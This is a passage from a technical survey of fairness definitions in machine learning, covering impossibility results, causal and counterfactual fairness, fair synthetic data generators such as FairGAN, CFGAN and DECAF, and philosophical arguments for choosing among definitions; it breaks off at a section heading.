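For predictors that use only epsilon-fair features, g is at most 1 − 2 × (lowest BER), as shown earlier. Adult's base-rate difference is 0.199, so if the lowest BER for its features were 0.45, the error rates would have to add up to at least 0.099. With that base-rate difference, this lower bound on the error rates is positive only when the BER is above about 0.40. Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured a BER of 0.386 after their repair, which makes the bound negative, so it doesn't restrict the error rates.

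Matsui Smola and Smola consider a stronger requirement, which places two conditions on the features. The first is that the features have the same distribution in both groups. The second is that they also have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome. The first condition alone is full epsilon-fairness, and features that meet it can still help predict the outcome. If both conditions hold and the base rates differ, the features carry no information about the outcome. As with approval rates, this is because the groups mix people with Y = 1 and Y = 0 in different proportions, so the mixtures can match only if the features have the same distribution for both outcomes.

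### Approximate fairness in practice

These theorems mostly concern exact equality, and the conflicts can shrink quickly once small differences are acceptable. In the lending example with equal precision, the false-positive rates differed by 17 points. If the lender instead allows a precision of 0.75 in group 1 and 0.65 in group 0, with the same miss rate of 0.3, the false-positive rates become 0.23 and 0.16, a difference of 7 points.

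*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments that used 18 real datasets and found many models that were approximately fair by supposedly incompatible measures. It concludes that impossibility theorems often overstate the practical problem.

Matsui Smola and Smola show how the size of the conflict depends on the base rates. Call the difference between a predictor's true-positive and false-positive rates its signal. In each group,

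signal ≤ (parity gap + error-rate gap) / |p₁ − p₀|,

where the error-rate gap is the larger of the differences between the groups in true-positive and false-positive rates. If the base rates differ by 20 points, a predictor with a signal of 0.5 needs gaps that add up to at least 10 points. If they differ by 2 points, a total of 1 point could be enough. This agrees with the 18 datasets only where base rates are fairly close or the tolerance is generous, so a finding that models are "approximately fair" says little without both numbers.

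They also trained three kinds of fair feature encoder on Adult, COMPAS and Californian census data. Most of the classifiers fell well short of the bound, so the methods were losing more signal than the theorem requires. A rule that drew approval thresholds at random, separately for each group, came much closer to the bound. With this rule, exact equalised odds required no loss of signal in the group that was harder to predict, but decisions for the other group had to become less accurate to match.

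### Where the difference in base rates comes from

If a predictor can't satisfy every condition, someone has to choose. Anthis and Veitch argue that the choice can depend on why the recorded base rates differ. They consider three sources of bias and show that counterfactual fairness corresponds to a different condition in each:

- **Measurement error.** In the earlier crime example, race affects only which crimes appear in the records. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to parity.
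- **Selection on the label.** A medical dataset includes only people who had laboratory tests, and both sick people and richer people are more likely to have them. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalised odds.
- **Selection on the features.** A bank has data only on its own customers, and people choose the bank partly because of their finances and partly because of their group. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to calibration.

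The reasoning starts from a predictor that uses only the part of the features that S doesn't affect. Under measurement error, nothing connects that part to S, so the predictions are independent of S. In the medical dataset, selection links that part to S, but only through the disease. The predictions are therefore independent of S among people with the same disease status, which is equalised odds. In the bank's data, S is connected to repayment only through the features, so S doesn't help predict repayment once the features are known.

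That last step works for a score that keeps all the relevant information in the features, but it can fail for the yes-or-no predictions that the theorem also covers. Suppose the bank approves two kinds of customer, with 60% and 90% chances of repaying. If most approved customers in group 1 are the safer kind and most in group 0 are the riskier kind, precision will differ between the groups even though the bank ignores S.

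Anthis and Veitch tested the correspondences by adding a simulated sensitive attribute to the Adult data and introducing each bias artificially. Their counterfactually fair predictor had these differences between groups:

| Source of bias | Parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.001 | 0.091 | −0.816 |
| Selection on the label | 0.132 | −0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection on the features | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

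In each row, the predicted measure is close to zero and the others are not. An auditor who enforced parity on data selected on the label would enforce the wrong condition.

Under measurement error, the experiment's fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%). Anthis and Veitch prove that under selection on the features, the counterfactually fair predictor that is most accurate on the biased data is also the most accurate predictor overall on the unbiased data. The same holds under selection on the label if selection leaves the overall share of each label unchanged. They don't prove this for measurement error.

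All of this needs a strong assumption beyond faithfulness and the absence of common causes of S and the other variables. The link between S and Y must be "purely spurious", meaning that S doesn't affect Y and that, within each group, the features S affects add nothing to the prediction of Y once the unaffected features are known. The lending file violates this assumption because group affects postcode and postcode affects approval. Anthis and Veitch name the assumption as a key limitation. It excludes many of the cases that motivated counterfactual fairness, where discrimination changes people's real outcomes.

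### Choosing a different outcome to predict

Kusner and colleagues claim that counterfactual fairness makes the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity irrelevant. They argue that if nothing causes both S and Y, an association between the two means that S causes Y, which makes Y the wrong basis for decisions. They recommend instead predicting a substitute outcome, built from variables that S doesn't cause but that still help to predict Y. The substitute is independent of S under the model, so its base rates are equal across groups and the conflict doesn't arise.

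The logic is sound, but it resembles relabelling with a causal justification. Suppose half of each group is qualified for work, and no unqualified person repays a loan. In group 1, every qualified person finds a job and repays. In group 0, prejudiced employers turn away 40% of the qualified people, who then default. The repayment rates are therefore 50% in group 1 and 30% in group 0. A lender who approves exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors if the outcome is qualification. If the outcome is repayment, the same decisions have a precision of 100% in group 1 and 60% in group 0, and false-positive rates of 0% and 29%.

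So the conflict is irrelevant only to someone who agrees that qualification is the right standard. That position is reasonable here, since the defaults result from other people's prejudice. But the lender still loses money on them, and borrowers who default may be worse off than if they had never had the loan. The argument also assumes that no hidden cause or selection explains the association. Anthis and Veitch's medical and banking examples violate this assumption, and in them a counterfactually fair predictor need not satisfy parity.

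### When every stakeholder prefers another policy

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, examine how much causal definitions of fairness get in the way of the results people want. Their example is a college with a limited number of places. Its stakeholders all want more graduates and are neutral or positive about diversity, but they disagree on how much to value it. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if every stakeholder would prefer another policy that fits within the available places.

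They prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness is strongly dominated. The same holds for path-specific fairness and for a causal version of equalised odds, and they extend the argument to ordinary equalised odds. The theorem has three main conditions:

- Stakeholders agree on how to rank applicants within each group, and on which applicants are worth admitting at all.
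- The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, with no large clusters of applicants of exactly equal value.
- "Almost every" allows exceptions, but they are negligible in a technical sense.

The undominated policies all admit the most promising applicants in each group, down to some cut-off for that group. Equalised odds requires equal admission rates among applicants who would not graduate, so one group's cut-off determines the other's. The number of places then fixes both, which leaves at most one candidate policy. That policy must also give equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate, which happens only by coincidence.

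In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, where race affected education and so test scores, counterfactual fairness required the college to admit people by lottery. Under counterfactual fairness, the chance of admission for the applicant with the highest chance must equal the average chance over all the scores that applicant might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every chance in it equals that maximum. If every score is possible, everyone in the other group must therefore have the highest chance, and the same argument in reverse shows that everyone in the applicant's own group must have it too. Adding a feature that race doesn't affect, such as age, would let the college select by age but still not by test score.

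The lottery result depends on uncertainty about individuals. If changing race shifted everyone's score by the same number of points, the college could be counterfactually fair by using cut-offs that differ by that number. This is a special case of the assumption that people keep their rank. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider it unrealistic for test scores. The result also assumes that the college decides from recorded data. A college that could observe ability directly, and knew that race didn't affect it, could admit by ability.

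The general theorem does not cover another causal definition, counterfactual predictive parity. This definition requires only that rejected applicants in both groups would have been equally likely to graduate if admitted. It still leads to dominated policies in some common cases, including the admissions example.

One reply to the theorem is that its class of stakeholders leaves out the people most likely to want a causal definition. Someone who thinks it wrong for race to affect admission through unequal schooling might accept fewer graduates and less diversity to prevent it, and the theorem doesn't show that this person is mistaken. The recorded outcome may also be biased. If discrimination lowers one group's recorded graduation rate, a policy that looks worse on the records might be better by a fairer measure, as in Anthis and Veitch's experiment with measurement error.

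The theorem also doesn't establish how much better the alternative policy is. The lottery is an extreme case, and elsewhere the loss could be small. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) argues from causal models that fairness and utility are almost always in tension, but acknowledges earlier work that found the trade-off negligible in practice. It adds that studies reporting no trade-off often test equalised odds or calibration. Unlike parity, those two conditions allow a perfect predictor even when base rates differ.

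## Tests of data made fair by one definition and measured by another

People usually repair a dataset, or generate a synthetic one, so that models trained on it will treat real people fairly. Whether this works depends on which people the test covers. For example, if the S column is filled in at random, the file will pass the tests for statistical parity and epsilon-fairness, apart from chance differences. But a model trained on that file can still favour one real group, as the lending file showed.

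### Fairness relative to a population

van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, build the population into the definition. Let P′ be the distribution of the repaired or synthetic data, and let P be the distribution of the people on whom someone will use a model. Choose a fairness condition for predictors, such as statistical parity. P′ is then fair with respect to P if the best predictor of Y trained on data from P′ meets the condition for people from P.

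When the group labels in the lending file are randomised, the best yes-or-no predictor has a gap of about zero if P is the relabelled file, but 80 points if P is the original applicants. Van Breugel and colleagues consider the relabelled file an uninteresting choice of P because anyone can then satisfy the definition by randomising or deleting S.

They define fairness by the best predictor because a publisher may not trust later users to care about anything but accuracy. This assumes that those users have enough data and a flexible enough model to find that predictor. The definition does not guarantee that a worse model will be fair.

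Even joint independence, the strongest statistical condition so far, doesn't guarantee fairness in this sense. The repaired lending file that satisfied it had half of each group in each postcode, with approval rates of 60% in the north and 50% in the south. A model that approves applicants from any postcode with a rate above 50% will approve everyone in the north and no one in the south, so it approves half of each group in the repaired file. But the repair changed 80 people's postcodes only in the file. Among the actual applicants, the gap between the groups' approval rates is 80 points again, unless someone repairs their features too.

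Eitan et al. (2022), in *Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models*, found the same problem in experiments. They reproduced results from an earlier generator whose synthetic data had a low parity gap, and showed that a classifier trained on those data could still have a high gap on real data. This happened at most settings of the penalty for unfairness. The exceptions were a very large penalty, which made the model collapse to the most frequent outcome, and a penalty too small to make the synthetic data fair.

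### FairGAN's two discriminators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into records, and the discriminator learns to tell those records from real ones. As training goes on, the generated records become harder to distinguish from real ones.

FairGAN adds a second discriminator. Its generator takes a value of S, drawn at the same frequencies as in the real data, and produces X and Y to go with it. The first discriminator sees X, Y and S and learns to tell real records from generated ones. The second sees only the generated X and Y and learns to tell which group they belong to. Xu and Zhang train the generator to make both discriminators fail. They prove that, with the best possible discriminators, the generator minimises the following quantity, apart from a constant:

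2 × JSD(real records, generated records) + 2λ × JSD(generated group 1, generated group 0).

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The number λ sets the weight given to fairness.

The two terms can't both be zero unless the real data were already fair. If the generated records match the real ones exactly, they reproduce the differences between groups. In the lending file, a perfect match requires approval rates of 75% and 35%, while fairness requires equal rates. Training therefore ends in a compromise. The same conflict can arise outside GANs. *FairTabGen* (2025), a generator of synthetic health records that draws on counterfactual fairness, is also designed to match the original distribution while satisfying fairness constraints, and it can't do both fully when the original data violate those constraints.

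Xu and Zhang compare FairGAN with two naive generators. The first produces X and Y without using S, then assigns S at random. The second has two discriminators, but the one that checks for realism doesn't take S as input, so it can't test whether a record is realistic for its group. At its optimum, both synthetic groups have the average of the two real groups' distributions, which amounts to shuffling the group labels.

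The difference shows in a toy dataset whose one feature is centred on 1 in one group and on 3 in the other. The naive generators gave each synthetic group two peaks, one from each real group. FairGAN changed the feature itself, giving each group roughly a single bell curve, with similar means.

### FairGAN's results on real people

Xu and Zhang then generated synthetic versions of the Adult income records, five with each method, with sex as S. They trained classifiers on each version without giving them S, and tested them on both synthetic and real records. These are the results for a linear support vector machine:

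| Training data | Parity gap in the data | Classifier's gap on synthetic records | Classifier's gap on real people | Accuracy on real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.199 | – | 0.178 | 84.7% |
| Ordinary GAN | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.171 | 83.6% |
| Naive, random S | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.158 | 83.4% |
| Naive, shuffled S | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.158 | 83.6% |
| FairGAN | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.046 | 82.2% |

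The outcomes in the naive datasets are fairer than those in FairGAN's, but a classifier trained on the naive datasets treats real people barely more fairly than one trained on an ordinary GAN's data. FairGAN removed about three quarters of the classifier's gap and lowered its accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

FairGAN also made the data fairer by the epsilon-fairness definition, raising a linear classifier's BER in predicting sex from 0.154 to 0.386. The researchers couldn't calculate a comparable figure for the naive datasets because nobody knows which real group a generated record with a random label would belong to.

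FairGAN's theory doesn't guarantee its good result on real people. The repaired lending file meets the independence condition that FairGAN aims for, but a model trained on it still has an 80-point gap. The gap on real people also varied widely across the five FairGAN datasets, with an average of 0.046 and a standard deviation of 0.042. For a decision tree, the average was 0.075 and the standard deviation 0.064. A publisher who releases only one such dataset could easily release one that produces a much larger gap than the average.

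### CFGAN's causal measures

FairGAN does not account for what causes the association between S and Y. *Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduces CFGAN, which uses a causal graph supplied by the user. Its first generator has a small network for each variable, which takes that variable's causes and some noise as inputs, much like a structural equation. Its second generator shares these networks and the noise but sets S to 1 or 0. One discriminator compares the first generator's records with real ones. The other is trained to predict which value of S produced the second generator's outcomes.

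Xu, Wu and colleagues apply three kinds of causal measure to the data:

- The total effect is the favourable rate if everyone had S = 1, minus the rate if everyone had S = 0.
- A path-specific effect counts only the influence that travels along chosen paths. Their test of indirect discrimination on Adult used the paths through marital status.
- The counterfactual effect is the difference S would make among people with certain recorded features.

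To measure the counterfactual effect, CFGAN generates a record and checks whether it has the chosen features. If it does, CFGAN uses the same noise to generate the record again with S changed. This resembles the abduction, action and prediction steps for a real person.

The Adult experiment used only race and native country as the chosen features, each reduced to two values, which gave four subgroups. The effect of sex ranged from 0.127 to 0.202 in the real data and from −0.048 to 0.021 in CFGAN's data, which is within the paper's tolerance of 0.05. The researchers also relabelled the data with one of Kusner and colleagues' methods, which uses only features that sex doesn't affect. This reduced the effect to zero, but all four classifiers trained on the result had an accuracy of 76.15%, about what one would get by predicting a low income for everybody.

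This is a much weaker test than counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it, because their definition conditions on all of a person's recorded features. The average effect in a broad subgroup can be zero even when individuals in it are affected in opposite directions, as in the Mismatch dataset.

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, criticise CFGAN on two further grounds. One, for which they cite earlier work, is that CFGAN concerns interventions rather than counterfactuals. The lending file shows why this can matter. If S is set to the same value for everyone, the lender approves 80% of the people who then live in the north, whichever value is chosen, so the interventional condition holds. The counterfactual condition starts with the people who live in the north now and lets their postcodes change with S, and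 it fails for 180 of the 200 applicants.

This objection doesn't seem to apply to CFGAN's counterfactual version, which reuses the noise from the original record. It also makes no difference to the Adult experiment, because sex doesn't affect race or native country in the causal graph, so the interventional and counterfactual conditions give the same numbers.

The other objection, that CFGAN has no theoretical guarantee, is harder to answer. Xu, Wu and colleagues assume that the effects they measure can be determined from the data. Since many sets of structural equations fit the same data, a generator can match the records' distribution and still produce the wrong counterfactuals. Ma and colleagues offer a guarantee for their own method, which trains predictors instead of generating data, but they assume that each feature S affects always rises or always falls as its noise increases. Changing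 S must then either preserve people's ranks or exactly reverse them. This is close to the assumption about ranks that was hard to believe for SAT scores.

*Counterfactual Fairness in Synthetic Data Generation* (Abroshan, Khalili and Elliott) and the later *Imposing Fairness Constraints in Synthetic Data Generation* (Abroshan, Elliott and Mahdi Khalili, 2024) also deal with generators for counterfactual fairness. The second paper presents a general framework that also covers other fairness constraints.

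### FairGAN and CFGAN on the same causal measures

Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks*, scored FairGAN and CFGAN on the same causal effects, alongside a method of their own. Their method keeps the real records and gives more weight to people whose predicted outcome changes little when S changes. These are the results for Adult, where distance measures how far each dataset is from the original:

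| Data | Total effect | Indirect effect | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.185 | 0.177 | 0 |
| FairGAN | 0.002 | 0.015 | 5.2 |
| CFGAN | 0.011 | 0.003 | 1.8 |
| Reweighted | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.7 |

The total effect was smaller in FairGAN's data than in CFGAN's, even though FairGAN uses no causal graph. This was also true on COMPAS, where the total effect was 0.008 for FairGAN and 0.036 for CFGAN.

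Under ignorability, the total effect equals the parity gap, so removing one removes the other. Xu, Wu and colleagues measured a total effect of 0.194 in their version of Adult, close to the parity gap of 0.199 in the FairGAN experiment. For sex in these data, the causal test therefore largely repeats the parity test. A dataset in which another variable strongly affects both S and Y would be a harder test for FairGAN.

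FairGAN preserved the data less well. Xu, Wu and colleagues found this too, and suggest that FairGAN removes too much information because it can't separate the effects of S from mere associations with S.

Neither paper measured FairGAN's counterfactual effects, even in broad subgroups. The comparison therefore shows that data made fair by a statistical definition can have small average causal effects, but it provides no evidence that such data are counterfactually fair to individuals.

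When Zhao and colleagues reweighted Adult to repair it for sex, older people from Europe or Asia tended to get the highest weights, and younger black people from Caribbean countries tended to get lower ones. They present this as a way to understand where the bias in the data lies. But the repair for sex also gave a racial minority less influence on any model trained on the data, and a test that compares only men and women wouldn't detect this.

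### DECAF: cutting arrows in the causal graph

DECAF, like CFGAN, has a separate network for each column, with that column's causes as inputs. It first learns the original data, including its biases, and removes the unfair links only when it generates new records. To cut the arrow from postcode to approval, it generates a postcode as usual but gives the approval network a different one, for example one drawn at random. The postcode column stays the same but no longer influences approval.

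van Breugel and colleagues turn three fairness definitions into sets of cuts:

- For fairness through unawareness, they cut the direct arrow from S to Y.
- For statistical parity, they cut every direct link between Y and anything associated with S in the target population.
- For conditional fairness, they keep the links to features that are unrelated to S once the legitimate factors are known.

The lending file's graph has no direct arrow from S to Y, so unawareness requires no cut and the later model keeps its 80-point gap. Parity requires cutting the arrow from postcode to approval. The approval step then uses postcodes drawn at random, which gives every synthetic applicant a 55% chance of approval. The best model trained on these records approves everyone, so it has no gap on real applicants but has learned nothing about whom to approve.

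The postcodes still identify 90% of people's groups, so the lowest BER remains 0.10. DECAF's file satisfies parity, and its outcomes are counterfactually fair in the generator's own causal model, but it is no better than the original by epsilon-fairness. DECAF cuts the link between features and outcome instead of weakening the link between group and features, as FairGAN does. Its approach carries over to real people more reliably, because their postcodes can reveal their group without affecting a model that doesn't use postcodes.

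DECAF's cuts provide protection only for the outcome its user had in mind, not for models trained to predict a different column. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that most fair generators focus on a single task chosen in advance.

van Breugel and colleagues tested DECAF on Adult by training a neural network on each synthetic dataset and applying it to the real distribution. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random person with Y = 1 above a random person with Y = 0. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Direct influence is how much the prediction changes if one switches S and leaves the other features alone.

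| Training data | Direct influence of S | Parity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.116 | 0.180 | 0.807 |
| FairGAN | 0.009 | 0.097 | 0.766 |
| DECAF, unawareness | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.765 |
| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.769 |
| DECAF, parity | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.672 |

FairGAN's gap here is about twice the gap reported in its own paper. The two experiments used different versions of Adult and different classifiers, and the classifier here could use S. DECAF's parity version removed almost the whole gap but lost much more accuracy than the other two.

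Accuracy also depends on the population a model is tested on. In a second experiment, the researchers altered credit records to deny credit to some members of one ethnic group. They trained generators on the altered records, trained models on the generated data, and tested those models on the original records. The fair versions of DECAF produced more accurate models than either FairGAN or DECAF without any cuts. Removing a bias lowers accuracy if the test data contain the same bias, but can improve it otherwise.

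For parity or unawareness, DECAF needs only a causal graph that gets certain independences right, even if it isn't the true graph. But counterfactual fairness requires the graph's arrows to point the right way, and hidden common causes would have to be corrected for, which is often impossible.

### Nine generators and the cost of each cut

Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, tested whether DECAF's cuts would work in nine other generators: four GANs, two diffusion models and three marginals-based methods. Diffusion models learn to turn noise into realistic records by removing the noise. Marginals-based methods count how often values occur together in selected pairs of columns and generate records that reproduce those counts, so a cut means leaving out certain pairs. Six of the nine generators add noise to protect privacy,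 and the researchers ran each of those at three privacy levels.

In all, they completed 2,520 runs on Adult and COMPAS. They trained a classifier on each synthetic table and measured its parity gap on real people, whichever definition had guided the cuts. On Adult, the results for two of the families were:

| Cuts | Diffusion: gap | Diffusion: AUC | Marginals-based: gap | Marginals-based: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
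| None | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.210 | 0.794 |
| Unawareness | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.795 |
| Conditional fairness | 0.039 | 0.622 | 0.125 | 0.737 |
| Parity | 0.025 | 0.493 | 0.103 | 0.640 |

Golob and colleagues conclude that causal diffusion produced the fairest data of any family. But after the parity cut, a classifier trained on that data had an AUC of 0.493, no better than chance. A classifier that made no use of people's records would have an AUC of 0.5 and no gap. The researchers excluded runs where the classifier was poor even without cuts, so that a failure to learn wouldn't count as fairness, but they didn't apply the same filter after the cuts. The conditional version of the cut is more useful, but the classifier still lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

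The usual checks on synthetic data would hardly reveal this loss. The researchers compared pairs of columns in the synthetic table with the same pairs in the real one, and the cuts changed the distance between them by 0.004 or less on average. Most pairs don't include the outcome, so a cut that destroys the link between features and outcome barely affects the average.

Unawareness had no effect with diffusion on Adult, although it had reduced the gap to 0.054 in the DECAF experiment. The two papers used different causal graphs. Golob and colleagues drew theirs by hand, while van Breugel and colleagues used one that other researchers had derived from the data. The effect of cutting a direct arrow depends on how much of the disparity passes through it in the graph. For the marginals-based generators, which construct their graphs automatically, the check on Adult found no direct link between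 the sensitive attributes and income that unawareness could remove.

In 47% of its runs, a GAN with added privacy noise generated a table in which everyone had the same outcome. Such a table satisfies statistical parity perfectly but is useless for training a model.

The researchers also compared their cuts with standard repairs of a synthetic table, including reweighing and feature repair. They made four comparisons, using one marginals-based generator at two privacy levels on Adult and COMPAS. Reweighing widened the classifier's gap on real people in three of them, for example from 0.068 to 0.087 on Adult. Feature repair widened it in all four, for example from 0.190 to 0.205 on COMPAS. The parity cut reduced the gap to 0.010 or less on Adult, but only to 0.067 and 0.148 on COMPAS. Adjusting the trained classifier's predictions to equalise error rates worked better there, with gaps of about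 0.02.

These comparisons are weak evidence about which method is best, because every classifier was at most about one percentage point more accurate than predicting the same outcome for everyone. Golob and colleagues also stress that later users of the data can't undo cuts made inside the generator. This is an advantage over changes to the classifier, but less clearly one over repairs to the table, since a publisher could make those before releasing the data.

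Despite its title, the paper doesn't test counterfactual fairness, and it uses "CF" to mean conditional fairness. Cutting every causal path from S to Y makes the synthetic outcomes counterfactually fair within the generator's own model. But a classifier trained on them might still use features that S affects in real people, and checking this would require a causal model of those people.

*Structure Selection for Fairness-Constrained Differentially Private Data Synthesis* also enforces one definition and measures another. Its generator makes the outcome independent of S given the admissible columns, and the experiments measure both the remaining dependence and how closely a downstream model satisfies equalised odds. On five datasets, the paper reports a better balance of fairness and usefulness than PreFair, an earlier private generator with the same kind of constraint. But reducing conditional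 dependence in the data doesn't guarantee more equal error rates in a model.

### Generated text

Large language models can also write synthetic records, producing several related facts at once. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who wants made-up applicants for testing an employment service. The analyst supplies each person's age and sex, and the model writes a story that includes their education, employment and salary. The analyst wants to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep its effects through education.

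Their method takes population data and a causal graph, removes the effects the user chooses, and draws the person's details from the resulting "fair world". The language model then puts those details into words. Users can exempt paths they consider justified, as with conditional fairness and path-specific counterfactual fairness. If sex also affects some causes of an exempted variable, exempting those causes too is enough to make the permitted effects calculable.

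A user might also supply an applicant's age, education, job and salary and ask the model to fill in their sex. Okanović and colleagues remove the unfair effects before using these details. Job and salary would then add no information about sex beyond what age and education already provide. This resembles epsilon-fairness, but only within the fair world. Someone who knows the actual labour market could still guess an applicant's sex from their salary.

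### Data that serve one group worse

The methods so far treat the real data as the source of unfairness. Andrey and colleagues instead assume that the real data are sound and ask whether synthetic data are equally useful for every group. They call unequal usefulness disparate impact, a use of the term unrelated to the 80 percent rule.

This definition starts with a use for the data and a measure of how well the data serve it. The usefulness lost by replacing real data with synthetic data must be equal across groups, up to a chosen tolerance. Suppose a model trained on real records is correct for 85% of group 1 and 80% of group 0, and a model trained on synthetic records is correct for 83% and 72%. The losses are 2 and 8 points, so the synthetic data fail at any tolerance below 6 points.

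An exact copy of the real data is fair by this definition because neither group loses anything in the copying, so a perfect copy of Adult would pass despite its parity gap of 0.199. Data repaired for parity could fail, because the repair might distort one group's records more than the other's.

Unequal losses can arise even when the groups are the same size. If the relationships between columns are more complicated in one group, a simple generator may represent that group badly and the other well. Andrey and colleagues propose training a separate generator for each group, which allows more complicated relationships within each group. But each generator then learns from fewer records, which can make the data worse for a small group.

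## Arguments for choosing one definition over another

Someone who wants a fair dataset often has to choose which definition matters most. The choice depends partly on where they believe the recorded differences came from and partly on which differences they consider unfair.

### Trusting the data or assuming equal groups

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, offer a way to state those beliefs. They distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on, which they call the construct space, from the recorded features and the decisions themselves. A college might want to admit people for their intelligence and grit, but it sees only test scores and survey answers. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so anyone who uses the records has to assume something about it.

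One assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that the records reflect people's real qualities with only small errors. Another is "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have nearly the same distribution of real qualities. Under the second assumption, a large recorded difference must result from how the records were made. For example, Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that SAT verbal questions work differently for African-American students.

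If the groups really are equal, decisions that satisfy parity provably preserve the relation between the groups, a property called non-discrimination. If the groups differ, parity gives the better-qualified group worse decisions, on the whole, than its qualifications warrant. But if the records are biased, treating people with similar records similarly carries the bias into the decisions.

Friedler and colleagues associate similar treatment of similar individuals with trust in the data, and parity with distrust of it. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the important difference is between these assumptions about the data, not between individual and group measures. Someone who trusts the data could also choose a group measure such as calibration, which allows unequal outcomes when base rates differ.

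### The case for parity

The argument for parity in a dataset can be set out as follows:

1. The groups are alike in the qualities that matter, or would be without past injustice.
2. So any recorded difference between them comes from biased measurement or an unjust history.
3. Fair data should not contain differences that come from either source.
4. Therefore a fair dataset has equal outcome rates.

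*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) examines two sources of bias. Measurement bias makes records differ from people's actual abilities. "Life's bias" makes people with the same potential at birth develop different abilities, for instance because they went to different schools. People aren't responsible for either, which is a reason to correct for both.

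However, people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a particular case of life's bias is unjust. Suppose parents in one culture read more bedtime stories, and their children do better on tests as a result. Luck egalitarians object to inequalities for which people aren't responsible, but others see nothing unjust in parents reading to their children.

The strongest objection is to the third premise. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a severe disorder that is more likely when the mother breathes polluted air during pregnancy but is otherwise equally likely in every group. Discrimination has left one group poor and living near chemical factories, so its children have the disorder more often. A treatment before birth cures the disorder but causes migraines, and a perfect test shows who needs the treatment.

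Suppose 20 in 1,000 pregnancies in the poorer group need treatment, and 10 in 1,000 in the other group. Equal treatment rates would then require at least 10 mistakes per 2,000 pregnancies. Each mistake would leave a child with the disorder untreated or give a healthy child migraines. Accurate treatment gives nobody a reason to complain, even though the difference in rates comes from injustice.

This refutes the third premise as a general rule, but lending is different because most refused applicants would rather have had the loan. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many benefits discussed in this field are bad for some recipients. For example, a student may be given a place at a university that is too demanding for them.

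Hertweck and colleagues also describe a case where parity seems right even though no injustice is involved. After a flood, rescue drones save the most lives by going to the crowded city, where one group lives. The other group lives in the suburbs and has perhaps a tenth of the chance of rescue. Everyone needs rescue equally, so they think the chances should be closer, though they would balance this against the number of lives saved. They consider this example less conclusive than the first. If it works, the argument for parity is equal need, which is separate from the argument above.

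### The case for epsilon-fairness

This argument is about what other people might do with the data:

1. A publisher can't control what later users predict from a dataset, or whether they want to discriminate.
2. If the features carry no information about S, any predictor that uses only those features selects both groups at the same rate.
3. Preventing unequal selection is worth the loss of information.
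4. Therefore the publisher should release only features that reveal nothing about S.

The second premise follows from the link between the BER and the parity gap. The argument doesn't require a causal model or a trustworthy outcome column.

The main objection is that the third premise underestimates what people lose. Without S, an auditor can't compare the groups, and a well-meaning user can't make legitimate adjustments. The car insurer, for example, needed to know drivers' race to correct for one group's preference for red cars. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) argues that protecting sensitive attributes by not collecting them supports discrimination in the US mortgage industry. Its example is about missing credit scores, though, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of missing race data.

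A publisher can partly answer the objection by keeping S in a separate file for auditors. But this doesn't restore the information that the repair removed from the features.

That loss matters most if the original differences were real. Friedler and colleagues place the feature repair by Feldman and colleagues among methods that assume "we're all equal", and interpret such repairs as attempts to reconstruct the construct space. All three also worked on the Feldman paper. The publisher's argument doesn't need that assumption, because a publisher could accept that the differences are real and still want to prevent their use.

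### The case for counterfactual fairness

Here the argument depends on what it means for an outcome to be unfair because of S:

1. An outcome is unfair to a person with respect to S exactly when their S makes a difference to it.
2. Some correlations between S and the outcome come from other sources, such as a common cause or who chose to apply.
3. Therefore fair data can contain those correlations, but no effects of S.

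The appeal of this view is clearest in cases like the school that admitted every strong applicant, where men's and women's admission rates differed only because fewer of the weak applicants were women.

One objection to the first premise is that it counts some harmless differences as unfair. These include the accurate treatment rates in the prenatal example, because a mother's group affects where she lives, which affects whether her child needs treatment. The path-specific version can exempt that path if someone judges it acceptable.

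The more serious objection is that the premise excludes some unjust differences. Suppose officials once kept people of one race out of a prosperous district, and their grandchildren are poorer as a result. If a grandchild is refused a loan because of this poverty, and their own race has no further effect, the refusal is counterfactually fair even though the disadvantage began with racial discrimination. As with the mother's race, the definition does not specify whether to treat the grandparents' race as sensitive.

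There are also the doubts about whether changing someone's race makes sense, and the proof by Nilforoshan and colleagues that counterfactually fair policies can leave every stakeholder in their model worse off.

### One gap with two histories

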